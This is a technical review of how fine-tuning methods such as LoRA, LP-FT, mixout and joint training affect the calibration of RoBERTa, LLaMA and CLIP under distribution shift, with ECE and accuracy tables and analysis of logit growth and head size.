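Three of the alternatives freeze the pretrained weights and train a small number of new ones. Adapters are small modules inserted after each sublayer of the network. LoRA trains low-rank corrections to the attention weights. Prefix tuning prepends trainable vectors to the keys and values in the attention layers.

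Two more methods train all the weights but pull them back towards their pretrained values $w_0$. Decay towards pretrained weights adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2$ to the loss. Mixout replaces randomly chosen weights with their pretrained values at every training step. For all three tasks, He and colleagues set the replacement probability to 0.9, the highest value they tried.

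The last two are versions of joint training, which He and colleagues proposed themselves. The model keeps practising the masked-word task while it learns to classify. The simpler version practises on the text of the classification dataset. The other practises on Wikipedia and uses distillation, which means that it learns to match the pretrained model's probabilities for each hidden word instead of just the correct word. Its loss is

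$$L = \alpha \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \in M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(x_i) \,\Vert\, p(x_i)\big)\Big] + L_{\text{cls}} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) \rVert$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $p_0$ and $p$ are the word probabilities of the pretrained and current models, $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $f(x)$ is the feature vector. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. (The paper's own formula has inconsistent signs.) Joint training takes 1.5 to 2 times as long as full fine-tuning.

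### Results on three shifts

Each task has one ID and one OOD dataset. In SNLI and MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI covers more kinds of text than SNLI. The second pair is Quora and Twitter. The third is SWAG and HellaSWAG, and HellaSWAG's creators chose wrong answers that fool pretrained models. All models trained for three epochs, and the figures are averages over five runs.

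**ECE in points (ID, then OOD, for each pair)**

| Method | SNLI | MNLI | Quora | Twitter | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.21 | 4.06 | 2.44 | 10.09 | 1.38 | 8.80 |
| Adapters | 1.32 | 1.98 | 1.37 | 9.84 | 3.25 | 11.13 |
| LoRA | 1.28 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 8.55 | 5.12 | 4.38 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.68 | 1.53 | 1.46 | 8.02 | 4.20 | 5.76 |
| Decay towards pretrained weights | 1.71 | 0.87 | 1.25 | 8.01 | 1.29 | 8.21 |
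| Mixout | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 5.75 | 0.78 | 7.52 |
| Joint training, task text | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.57 | 6.49 | 0.91 | 7.64 |
| Joint training, Wikipedia and distillation | 1.09 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 1.94 | 5.23 |

**Accuracy in percent**

| Method | SNLI | MNLI | Quora | Twitter | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.9 | 79.9 | 91.3 | 86.2 | 84.0 | 43.0 |
| Adapters | 91.3 | 79.2 | 90.2 | 85.6 | 82.4 | 43.9 |
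| LoRA | 89.9 | 77.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 43.2 |
| Prefix tuning | 89.1 | 76.1 | 87.7 | 85.3 | 80.7 | 42.9 |
| Decay towards pretrained weights | 91.1 | 78.4 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 84.2 | 42.7 |
| Mixout | 90.7 | 78.8 | 89.8 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 45.2 |
| Joint training, task text | 92.0 | 79.9 | 90.4 | 86.7 | 84.5 | 43.8 |
| Joint training, Wikipedia and distillation | 91.7 | 79.4 | 90.5 | 86.5 | 83.5 | 44.8 |

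The seven alternatives had lower OOD ECE than full fine-tuning in 20 of 21 comparisons, as hypothesized, but the gains were uneven. On MNLI, every alternative at least halved ECE. On Twitter, adapters lowered ECE by only 0.25 points, well within the variation between runs (the standard deviation was about 0.5 for both methods). LoRA, prefix tuning and decay towards pretrained weights still had ECEs of 8 points or more on Twitter.

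Only joint training on Wikipedia came close to solving the Twitter problem. It cut ECE from 10.1 points to 1.3 with no loss of OOD accuracy. However, it may have had an unfair advantage, because He and colleagues tuned it on "the ID/OD validation set", which apparently includes shifted data. They chose the learning rates for adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning by ID accuracy, and did not tune full fine-tuning, which used one fixed learning rate. Some of the gap between the methods could therefore come from how they chose the settings.

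Several results go against the hypothesis. Adapters had an ECE of 11.1 points on HellaSWAG, 2.3 points worse than full fine-tuning, which is too large a difference to come from variation between runs. Distillation should tie a model more closely to its pretrained state, but adding it to joint training on the task text raised HellaSWAG ECE from 7.6 points to 10.1. On SWAG itself, LoRA, prefix tuning and adapters were all clearly worse calibrated than full fine-tuning.

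### Was LoRA well calibrated or just less confident?

LoRA had an odd pattern of calibration error, with 5.1 points on SWAG (ID) and 4.4 on HellaSWAG (OOD), whereas full fine-tuning had 1.4 and 8.8. Lowering confidence on every input could produce this pattern. If a model is calibrated on ID data and overconfident by 9 points on OOD data, lowering its confidence by 5 points everywhere makes it underconfident by 5 points on ID data and overconfident by only 4 on OOD data. Its OOD calibration improves, although its confidence scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Label smoothing probably had a similar effect on RoBERTa in Desai and Durrett's experiments on the same two datasets.

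He and colleagues include no reliability diagram for LoRA on SWAG, in the main text or the appendix, so it is unknown whether LoRA was overconfident or underconfident. With an accuracy of 80.0% and an ECE of 5.1 points, its average confidence could have been anywhere from 75% to 85%. At 85%, LoRA would be about as confident as full fine-tuning but 4 points less accurate. At 75%, it would be clearly underconfident. The HellaSWAG results are weak evidence for the lower figure. The two methods had almost the same accuracy there, but LoRA's average confidence was at most 47.6%, whereas full fine-tuning's was about 51.8% if it was overconfident throughout.

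LoRA also lost 2 to 4 points of ID accuracy on every task and more than 2 points of OOD accuracy on MNLI. It probably fitted the training data less closely than full fine-tuning did, which usually makes a model less confident. Stopping full fine-tuning at the same ID accuracy might have given a similar ECE, but He and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't report NLL, which would have penalised LoRA's extra errors.

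Joint training on the task text matched full fine-tuning's accuracy on SNLI and MNLI, slightly exceeded it on SWAG and HellaSWAG, and had lower ECE on all four. Underfitting is therefore a less likely explanation for its lower ECE.

### Do preserved features cause the improvement?

The best evidence for a causal link is in the appendix, where He and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the weight of the masked-word task. As $\alpha$ increased, the features stayed closer to their pretrained values and ECE fell on both ID and OOD data. When $\alpha$ was too large, accuracy fell.

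But raising $\alpha$ also gives the classification loss less influence over the network, so the model has less opportunity to become overconfident. The experiment can't separate the two effects. He and colleagues also found that the penalty on feature size acts much like temperature scaling, so part of the benefit of joint training may come from smaller logits.

Keeping the sources of text distinguishable is also not enough to keep a model calibrated. Both versions of joint training kept Wikipedia passages clearly separate from the other texts in the plots, but the version that used task text was more confident about the Wikipedia passages than the version that used Wikipedia text. It was also more confident about passages from novels, which neither version had seen during fine-tuning. So the features contained the information, but the head didn't use it to lower confidence.

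*Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* also finds that a model's predictions can get worse while its features stay intact. After a classifier is fine-tuned on only some of its classes, its accuracy on the remaining classes drops sharply, but its features still distinguish those classes. The paper measures accuracy on the missing classes, not confidence under distribution shift.

Deliberately preserving pretrained features doesn't seem to be necessary either. He and colleagues' table includes results copied from an earlier paper on Mixup, which trains on blends of examples. Mixup had an OOD ECE of 1.4 points on MNLI, 4.0 on Twitter and 1.9 on HellaSWAG. That is better on HellaSWAG than all seven alternatives, and better on Twitter than all but joint training on Wikipedia. Mixup might happen to preserve features, but He and colleagues didn't measure this.

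*A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation that doesn't involve forgetting. It found that the more closely a model fits its training data, the more confident it becomes, whether its predictions are right or wrong. Early in training, accuracy rises too, so ECE can go up or down. Later, accuracy levels off while confidence keeps rising, and ECE gets steadily worse. A low ID calibration error may then just mean that a model is confident about everything and is right most of the time.

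They turned each classification task into a masked-word problem, so RoBERTa and T5 (another pretrained language model) did not need a new, randomly initialised head. The models still became overconfident. After fine-tuning on MNLI, T5 had 86.5% accuracy and 94.9% average confidence on that dataset. On ANLI, a set of examples written to fool language models, its accuracy was 31.3% and its average confidence was 85.6%. This rules out one simple version of the forgetting account, because keeping the format of the pretraining task did not prevent overconfidence. Full fine-tuning could still have distorted the features in these models.

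Chen and colleagues also varied adapter size and found that confidence rose with the number of trainable parameters. This suggests that small adapters help partly because they limit how closely the model can fit the training data. If so, preserved features would be a side effect of that limit. A cleaner test would compare models with equal training loss but different amounts of feature change.

### Later tests on decoder models

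Decoder models, which generate text one token at a time, can answer multiple-choice questions without the new head that RoBERTa needs. Researchers can therefore compare a fine-tuned decoder model with its own pretrained version.

Zhu and colleagues did this with the 2023 model LLaMA-7B, and cited He and colleagues' forgetting account as the reason to expect LoRA to help. They trained the model to follow instructions, either with LoRA or by full fine-tuning, then tested it on predicting the next word, on recalling names in Wikipedia sentences and on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. The LoRA models were better calibrated on all three. Extra epochs often raised their ECE by only about 0.1 points, but made the calibration of the fully fine-tuned models visibly worse. On MMLU, one of the LoRA models was better calibrated after its first epoch than the original LLaMA, so LoRA passed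 the strict test there. Zhu and colleagues also warn that underfitted models can be well calibrated. During the pretraining of another model, ECE on next-word prediction levelled off at a low value long before accuracy stopped improving.

LoRA freezes the pretrained weights, but this doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 11.2 points on ID science questions after LoRA training, and between 13.5 and 23.4 points on six shifted question sets. Penalising high confidence on training examples that matched the model's existing knowledge cut the ECE on the shifted sets to between 2.8 and 9.5 points. This method changed the loss but included no term to keep features near their pretrained values.

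Recent models also lose calibration when developers turn them into assistants. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six pretrained models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. With the same plain prompt, ECE was 4.0 to 10.3 points for the pretrained models and 8.0 to 38.4 for the instruction-tuned versions, and it rose for every model. Gemma 3 4B went from 6.2 points to 38.4 while its accuracy rose from 49% to 57%. These ECEs cover the probabilities of all four answer options, not just the chosen one. Instruction tuning often includes reinforcement learning, so the loss of calibration can't be attributed to supervised fine-tuning alone.

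Reducing forgetting still seems to help, but only partly. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) tests a training schedule meant to reduce it. The models stated their confidence as a number, and calibration was measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). In one setting, standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score by 14.7 points relative to the pretrained model and the new schedule raised it by 9.1, so both failed the strict test.

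*Continual Calibration* (2026) finds a similar gap when models learn several tasks in sequence. It uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Ten methods that protect accuracy on earlier tasks all left the actual rate well below the target. The cause was an outdated threshold for including answers in the set, rather than a lasting loss of ability. Recomputing the threshold with stored examples from each earlier task typically brought the rate to within two points of the target, without changing the training. This requires labelled examples from each task, which are often unavailable when the shift is unexpected.

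## How the head's starting weights and logit growth set confidence: RoBERTa on small classification tasks

A model can keep its pretrained features and still become overconfident if fine-tuning makes its logits too large. The logits are the product of the head and the features, so growth in either can raise confidence. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) measures both, along with calibration, in RoBERTa after full fine-tuning, LP-FT and LoRA. All these methods minimise the cross-entropy loss, which favours larger logits whichever weights they train.

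### Why cross-entropy enlarges the logits

Take one training example with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and correct class $y$, and multiply all its logits by a number $s$. The loss and its derivative are

$$L(s) = -s z_y + \log \sum_{k} e^{s z_k}, \qquad \frac{dL}{ds} = -\Big(z_y - \sum_k \hat p_k z_k\Big)$$

The sum in the derivative is the average of the logits, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model classifies the example correctly, $z_y$ is the largest logit and so exceeds this average. The derivative is then negative, so a larger $s$ always lowers the loss.

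With two classes, only the margin $m$ matters, which is the correct class's logit minus the other one. The derivative becomes $-m(1-\hat p_y)$. For an example with $m = 2$:

| Scale $s$ | Margin after scaling | Confidence | Loss | $dL/ds$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | −0.238 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | −0.036 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | −0.005 |

The pressure weakens as confidence rises but never disappears. Only misclassified examples push the scale down. For an example with a margin of −2, the derivative at $s = 1$ is 1.76, which is 7.4 times the size of the derivative for a correct example with a margin of 2. If all margins are of size 2, the scale settles at 1 when the model gets 7.4 examples right for each one it gets wrong, a training accuracy of 88%. It settles at 2 when the training accuracy is 98%.

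In this simple case, training matches confidence to accuracy on the training data. A model with 98% accuracy on its training examples and 88% on new ones is therefore overconfident by 10 points on the new ones. If the model fits every training example, the logit scale can grow without limit.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, its weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent are approximately $\hat w \log t$, where $\hat w$ points in the direction that separates the classes with the widest margin. Because the weights grow so slowly, doubling the logit margin takes roughly the square of the number of steps, for example 10,000 instead of 100. In practice, the learning rate, the number of epochs and any penalty on large weights therefore decide how confident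 the model becomes. The result applies directly to linear probing without such a penalty, since a probe is a linear classifier on frozen features. The paper covers deep networks only in a restricted case.

### Logit growth in trained networks

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, observed this in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. After they cut the learning rate at epoch 150, test loss and ECE both started to rise. The network was becoming more confident in its right and wrong answers alike, so the loss rose on misclassified images while it kept falling on correctly classified ones.

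Focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already classifies correctly with high confidence. Using it kept the head's weights smaller late in training and reduced overconfidence. Stopping cross-entropy training at the best validation ECE also improved calibration, but gave a much higher test error.

Logits grow on unfamiliar inputs too. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and found that its logit vectors grew longer during training, both for CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers. They then trained a second network with the length held fixed, so that it could lower its loss only by changing the vector's direction. At a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the original network also accepted 50% of the house numbers, and the second accepted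 only 8%. House numbers belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, so ECE is undefined on them.

Work from 2025 and 2026 finds similar growth in fine-tuned models. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked language models during supervised fine-tuning and found that the log-probabilities of most outputs rose from epoch to epoch, often while output quality fell. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* measured how far CLIP's logits moved from those of the original model. Small changes early in fine-tuning accompanied useful learning, but later changes affected confidence more than accuracy, and calibration got worse.

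Label smoothing removes the incentive for unlimited logit growth. With two classes and a target of 0.9 for the correct one, the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit is 2.2 above the other, and it rises if the gap widens further. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) showed in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that the term label smoothing adds to the loss is close to a direct penalty on the gaps between the largest logit and the others.

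Researchers fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on instructions and tested them on MMLU exam questions, which differ from the training data. Smoothing reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy, but it helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 much more than the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. They argue that a model with short feature vectors and a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability on one word as easily, so there is less overconfidence to remove.

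Combining two models can also shrink the margin. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026) merges the logits of a base model and a "sidekick" model. This moved the margins towards zero on every question set tested. According to the paper, that is why the combination is less overconfident.

### How the head controls learning in the features

Tomihari and Sato used the neural tangent kernel to separate what the head learns from what the features learn. For any two inputs, this kernel measures how much a small training step on one changes the model's output for the other. It is large when the same weights influence both outputs. The kernel is exact only for very small steps, so it best describes the beginning of training.

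For a small step with learning rate $\eta$ on $N$ training examples, the logits $f(x)$ of any input change by

$$\Delta f(x) = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Theta(x, x_i)\, \delta_i$$

where $\Theta$ is the kernel and $\delta_i$ is the error on example $i$, meaning the label vector minus the predicted probabilities. RoBERTa's logits have the form $f(x) = V\phi(x) + b$, with features $\phi(x)$, head weights $V$ and a bias $b$. Writing $V_0$ and $\phi_0$ for their values at the start of fine-tuning, the kernel splits into two parts:

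$$\Theta(x, x_i) = \underbrace{\big(\langle \phi_0(x), \phi_0(x_i) \rangle + 1\big) I}_{P(x,\,x_i)} + \underbrace{V_0\, \Theta^{\phi}(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top}_{F(x,\,x_i)}$$

$P$ describes learning in the head and depends only on the pretrained features. It is the whole kernel in linear probing. $F$ describes learning in the features, and $\Theta^\phi$ is the kernel of the feature extractor alone. The head appears twice in $F$ because the errors pass back through it to reach the features, and the changed features then pass forward through it to reach the logits. The features themselves change by

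$$\Delta \phi(x) = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Theta^{\phi}(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i$$

which contains the head only once. (If the features are linear and $x$ is orthogonal to every training input, this change is zero, as in Kumar and colleagues' two-layer network.)

If the head's weights are 10 times larger and the errors are the same, one training step changes the features 10 times as much and, through them, the logits 100 times as much. The model then reaches its targets in about a hundredth as many steps, so the features move only a tenth as far in total. For example, with a single feature, raising a logit by 2 requires raising the feature by 2 if the head weight is 1, but by only 0.05 if the weight is 40.

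Tomihari and Sato tested how the head's size affects feature change by multiplying its starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 100 before fine-tuning. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, with or without linear probing first. When the heads were large, linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) generally changed the features less than full fine-tuning did, except on CB, a dataset with only 225 training examples. This is good evidence that head size affects feature change, but they didn't measure calibration for the rescaled heads, so the experiment didn't directly test the effect of head size on confidence.

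They also calculated how much of the first logit change comes through the features, using a ratio of vector lengths. On RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs, the ratio was 0.21 for full fine-tuning and 0.99 for LP-FT. The LP-FT ratio is high partly because the head's weights are large, and partly because linear probing stops when the gradient for the head is close to zero. Nearly all learning after that has to come through the features, whatever the size of the head's weights.

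### Head size and calibration on RTE

RTE, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, has 2,241 training and 277 test examples. Tomihari and Sato trained for ten epochs and kept the version with the best validation score. The "head norm" is the square root of the sum of the squared head weights. The randomly initialised head started with a norm of 0.78.

| Method | Head norm | Feature change | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
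|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.78 | 21.2 | 74.7 | 21.16 | 5.13 |
| LP-FT | 31.0 | 3.3 | 76.8 | 21.72 | 5.48 |
| LoRA | 1.21 | 15.1 | 72.9 | 11.92 | 6.17 |
| LoRA after linear probing | 31.0 | 3.9 | 74.1 | 18.14 | 5.72 |

The heads after full fine-tuning and LP-FT differ fortyfold in size, yet the two models are about equally miscalibrated. Head norm alone therefore doesn't determine confidence. The margin between two classes is

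$$(v_1 - v_2) \cdot \phi(x) = \lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert \, \lVert \phi(x) \rVert \cos\theta$$

plus a difference in bias, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the rows of the head and $\theta$ is the angle between $v_1 - v_2$ and the features. A small head can produce a large margin if the features are long or point in the right direction.

For example, 96% confidence needs a margin of 3.2. Ignoring the bias, a head with norm 0.78 can produce that margin only if the features extend at least 2.9 along the direction $v_1 - v_2$. A head with norm 31 can produce it when they extend only 0.07. Full fine-tuning moved the features by 21.2, so it could easily reach 2.9. *FedLAS* (2026) uses the length of the feature vector as a proxy for a model's confidence.

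The similarity of the pretrained features helps explain why probing needed such large weights. On RTE, their average cosine similarity was 0.996, so the vectors for different sentence pairs were almost parallel, and the head had to magnify tiny differences between them. Even then, the probe got only 57.7% of the test examples right, so its large norm did not indicate a good classifier.

Full fine-tuning left the head's norm almost unchanged, probably because of the small learning rate. RoBERTa's head has 1,536 weights on a two-class task, so with a norm of 0.78, a typical weight is about 0.02. The Adam optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, here 0.00001. Over about 1,400 steps, that adds up to 0.014 at most, and much less if the steps point in different directions. The many layers below the head can together change the features far more. LoRA used a learning rate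 100 times higher, and its head's norm grew to 1.21.

The near-tie in ECE may also hide a difference in logit size. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model with 74.7% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 25.3 points on average. Full fine-tuning reached 21.2 of those 25.3 points, and LP-FT reached 21.7 of a possible 23.2. Both models were therefore close to certain about almost every example, and larger logits would hardly have raised their ECE. NLL has no such limit, but Tomihari and Sato don't report it.

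### Other datasets

Results from other tasks show more of an effect of probing first. These are the ECEs before temperature scaling, in points, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | LoRA | LoRA after linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 15.6 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 14.8 |
| RTE | 21.2 | 21.7 | 11.9 | 18.1 |
| BoolQ | 13.6 | 18.9 | 8.9 | 14.1 |
| WiC | 25.9 | 29.5 | 18.7 | 22.2 |
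| CoLA | 15.1 | 15.7 | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| SST-2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| MRPC | 10.7 | 10.4 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Average | 15.2 | 16.5 | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| Average after temperature scaling | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 5.7 |

(The table leaves out an eighth dataset, WSC, where accuracy was 63.46% for every method, apparently because the models always chose the more common class.)

LP-FT had a higher ECE than full fine-tuning on five of the seven datasets, and LoRA had a higher ECE with probing first than without it on all seven. The most reliable difference is on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with 3,270 test examples, where LP-FT's ECE was 5.3 points higher than full fine-tuning's. Starting from a probed head tends to make RoBERTa more overconfident, even though it keeps the features closer to their pretrained values.

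However, the increase in ECE doesn't track the head's norm. LP-FT ended with a head norm of only 12.7 on BoolQ and 109 on SST-2, a set of film reviews, but its ECE on SST-2 was only 1.1 points higher than full fine-tuning's.

Temperature scaling removed most of the differences between methods. Before scaling, the four average ECEs ranged from 10.7 to 16.5 points. Afterwards, all were within about half a point of one another. Dividing the logits by $T$ has the same effect as dividing the head's weights and bias by $T$, so it corrects a head that is too large. On ID data, then, these methods differed mainly in logit scale, which a developer can correct with a few hundred labelled examples. On CoLA, however, LP-FT still had an ECE of 9.5 points after scaling, while the other methods had less than 5.

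### From ID to shifted data

All these ECEs come from ID test sets. Tomihari and Sato also trained on Amazon reviews and tested on three other sentiment datasets, but report only accuracy there. LP-FT was 1.1 and 1.3 points more accurate than full fine-tuning on two of them and 0.2 points less accurate on the third. Those gaps are no larger than the variation between runs.

A temperature fitted on ID data may be too low under shift, as it was for RoBERTa on the Twitter paraphrases. Suppose that after scaling, a two-class model has logit margins of 2, which give 88% confidence and match its ID accuracy. If its accuracy drops to 75% on shifted data and the margins stay the same, it is overconfident by 13 points. To stay calibrated, it would need smaller margins on the shifted inputs, but cross-entropy on ID data doesn't train it to produce them.

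A large head could add to the problem by magnifying changes in the features. After LP-FT on the Amazon reviews, the head norm was 121. If the head's three rows, one per class, are equally long, a feature change of 0.05 along one row changes that class's logit by 3.5. After full fine-tuning, where the norm was 0.95, the same change would shift the logit by less than 0.03. But fully fine-tuned features also vary much more between inputs, so the head norms alone aren't enough to tell which model would have larger errors in confidence.

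The calibration ranking of fine-tuning methods can reverse between ID and shifted data. On Living-17, Trivedi and colleagues found that full fine-tuning was the best calibrated under shift, followed by linear probing and then LP-FT. The order was the opposite on ID data, where calibration error was 2.2 points for LP-FT and 11.3 for full fine-tuning. This may be because the fully fine-tuned model was underconfident on ID data, so when its accuracy fell from 95% to 72% under shift, it moved closer to the model's confidence. ID results such as those from RTE therefore can't show which method is better calibrated under shift.

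### Five ways to start the head

Early in fine-tuning, how the features change depends on the size of the errors, which Ren and colleagues call "energy", and on the head through which the errors reach the features, whose contribution they call "direction". Direction matters because the same error can change the features in useful or useless ways, depending on the head's weights.

A small random head gives each of two classes a probability near 50%, so the errors are large, and they reach the features through weights unrelated to the task. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the direction in which these errors pushed the features changed a lot during the first updates, so the features moved inconsistently. Despite this low starting confidence, full fine-tuning on RTE from such a head still ended up overconfident by about 21 points.

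If the head's weights start at zero ($V_0 = 0$), the formula for the feature change gives zero, so the first step trains only the head. The errors at that step are as large as with a small random head. For two classes with equally many examples, plain gradient descent moves $v_1 - v_2$ towards the difference between the classes' average features. The features start changing at the second step, when the head already contains some information about the task. Starting at zero therefore avoids a random first change to the features, but it doesn't prevent feature distortion, because Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers zero heads as well. It also doesn't limit logit growth later in training.

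Probing for a few epochs reduces the head's errors and gives it a useful direction, but leaves room for the features to adapt during fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues found that the features then grow longer without changing direction much, which makes the classes easier to separate. Longer features probably mean larger logits, so brief probing might produce more confident models than either a random head or a fully trained probe, but Ren and colleagues measured only accuracy.

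The accuracy results do support stopping probing early. On flower photographs, a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images reached 77.0% accuracy without probing, 84.9% after 200 epochs of probing and 86.8% with the best probing length. With a network pretrained on CIFAR-10, whose features suited flowers poorly, 200 epochs of probing reduced accuracy from 60.7% to 44.0%.

If a probe trained to convergence fits the training data well, little error is left, so fine-tuning barely changes the features. The model then largely inherits the probe's logit scale, which depends on how strongly the developer penalises large weights. CB has 225 training examples and RoBERTa has 768 features, so a linear head can almost certainly fit every label, and without a penalty its weights would grow without limit. Tomihari and Sato chose the penalty strength by cross-validation. The resulting weight norms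 ranged from 132 on SST-2 to 0.0002 on WSC, where the probe had apparently found nothing useful.

Label smoothing during probing keeps the probe from becoming too confident, so some error remains when fine-tuning begins. In a transfer from ImageNet to STL-10, it raised Ren and colleagues' validation accuracy from 97.6% to 97.9%. When they smoothed the labels only during fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 97.0%. The probe's confidence already exceeded the smoothed targets, so fine-tuning pushed the features in the opposite direction.

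A large starting head may also reduce pretraining's influence on the fine-tuned model. Anguita and colleagues study linear networks whose output weights are reset to a chosen size before fine-tuning. If that size is large enough, the network fits the new task with little change to its features, but pretraining no longer influences which solution it finds. These weights all start equally large, unlike those of a trained probe, so the result applies more directly to a large untrained head.

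If CLIP's head starts from text embeddings of the class names, the initial errors are those of the zero-shot model. These errors are small on examples the model confidently gets right, and they propagate back to the features through a head that already separates the classes. The initial logit scale comes from pretraining, so a small task dataset hasn't yet inflated it. Cross-entropy can still inflate it during fine-tuning, even with a frozen head, by making the features longer or aligning them more closely with the class embeddings.

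## CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet: full fine-tuning and LP-FT against the zero-shot model

Unlike RoBERTa, CLIP can do its task before fine-tuning, so researchers can compare the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one. Oh and colleagues made this comparison on ImageNet and found that full fine-tuning tripled CLIP's OOD calibration error and LP-FT doubled it.

### A classifier built from text

OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together with a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for matching each image in a batch to its own caption and each caption to its own image. Each encoder outputs a vector of length 1.

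To build a classifier, a developer turns the class names into captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Oh and colleagues used 80 templates per class and averaged the text vectors into one vector $t_k$ for each class $k$. An image with vector $u$ then gets the probabilities

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{s\, u \cdot t_k}}{\sum_j e^{s\, u \cdot t_j}}$$

where $s$ is a scale that CLIP learned in pretraining. It is 100 in OpenAI's models, so small differences in similarity matter. With two classes at similarities of 0.30 and 0.28, the first gets 88%. At 0.32 and 0.28 it gets 98%.

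### Results on five shifts

Oh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, for ten epochs. They tested it on ImageNet and five shifted datasets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places.

Besides full fine-tuning and LP-FT, they tested three methods that use CLIP's text encoder during training:

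- FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") continues the contrastive training on captions made from the class names. It updates both encoders and has no separate head.
- Lipsum-FT trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but adds a penalty for changing how images relate to randomly generated text.
- CaRot, their own method, adds self-distillation and an orthogonality constraint to contrastive training.

| Method | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | ID ECE | OOD ECE |
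|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 58.4 | 5.70 | 7.36 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.5 | 57.5 | 8.84 | 21.86 |
| LP-FT | 82.5 | 59.9 | 5.05 | 14.68 |
| FLYP | 82.7 | 59.4 | 6.35 | 18.36 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3 | 61.0 | 3.84 | 9.14 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 62.6 | 4.70 | 7.91 |

Every method raised ID accuracy by at least 13 points but also raised the average OOD ECE above the zero-shot level. LP-FT's ECE on ImageNet was slightly lower than zero-shot CLIP's, but its OOD ECE was twice as high.

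The averages hide large differences between the shifts:

| Method | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 5.48 | 5.41 | 9.67 | 8.50 | 7.80 |
| Full fine-tuning | 14.68 | 11.64 | 30.00 | 25.44 | 27.53 |
| LP-FT | 8.94 | 6.13 | 20.51 | 16.59 | 21.24 |
| FLYP | 11.71 | 9.67 | 24.35 | 22.00 | 23.83 |
| Lipsum-FT | 5.16 | 4.26 | 12.90 | 10.23 | 13.15 |
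| CaRot | 3.67 | 5.75 | 12.40 | 6.99 | 10.75 |

On ImageNet-R, LP-FT was almost as well calibrated as zero-shot CLIP, but on ObjectNet its ECE was 13 points higher. CaRot passed the strict test on ImageNetV2 and Sketch, where it was both more accurate and better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP. It failed narrowly on ImageNet-R and by about 3 points on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Lipsum-FT passed only on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet-R, it also had a lower ECE than zero-shot CLIP, but its accuracy was 2 points lower.

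Oh and colleagues didn't report variation between runs, because repeating the training would have taken too much compute. The gap between full fine-tuning and zero-shot CLIP is probably too large to be due to chance, but the half-point gap between CaRot and zero-shot CLIP might be.

FLYP keeps the pretraining loss but does not constrain the model's outputs to stay near their pretrained values. Lipsum-FT uses the same cross-entropy loss as full fine-tuning and also penalises changes to the pretrained relation between images and text. Its OOD ECE was half of FLYP's. Keeping the outputs close to the pretrained ones seems to protect calibration better than keeping the training objective. This fits He and colleagues' RoBERTa results on Twitter, where the best method also made the model match its pretrained outputs.

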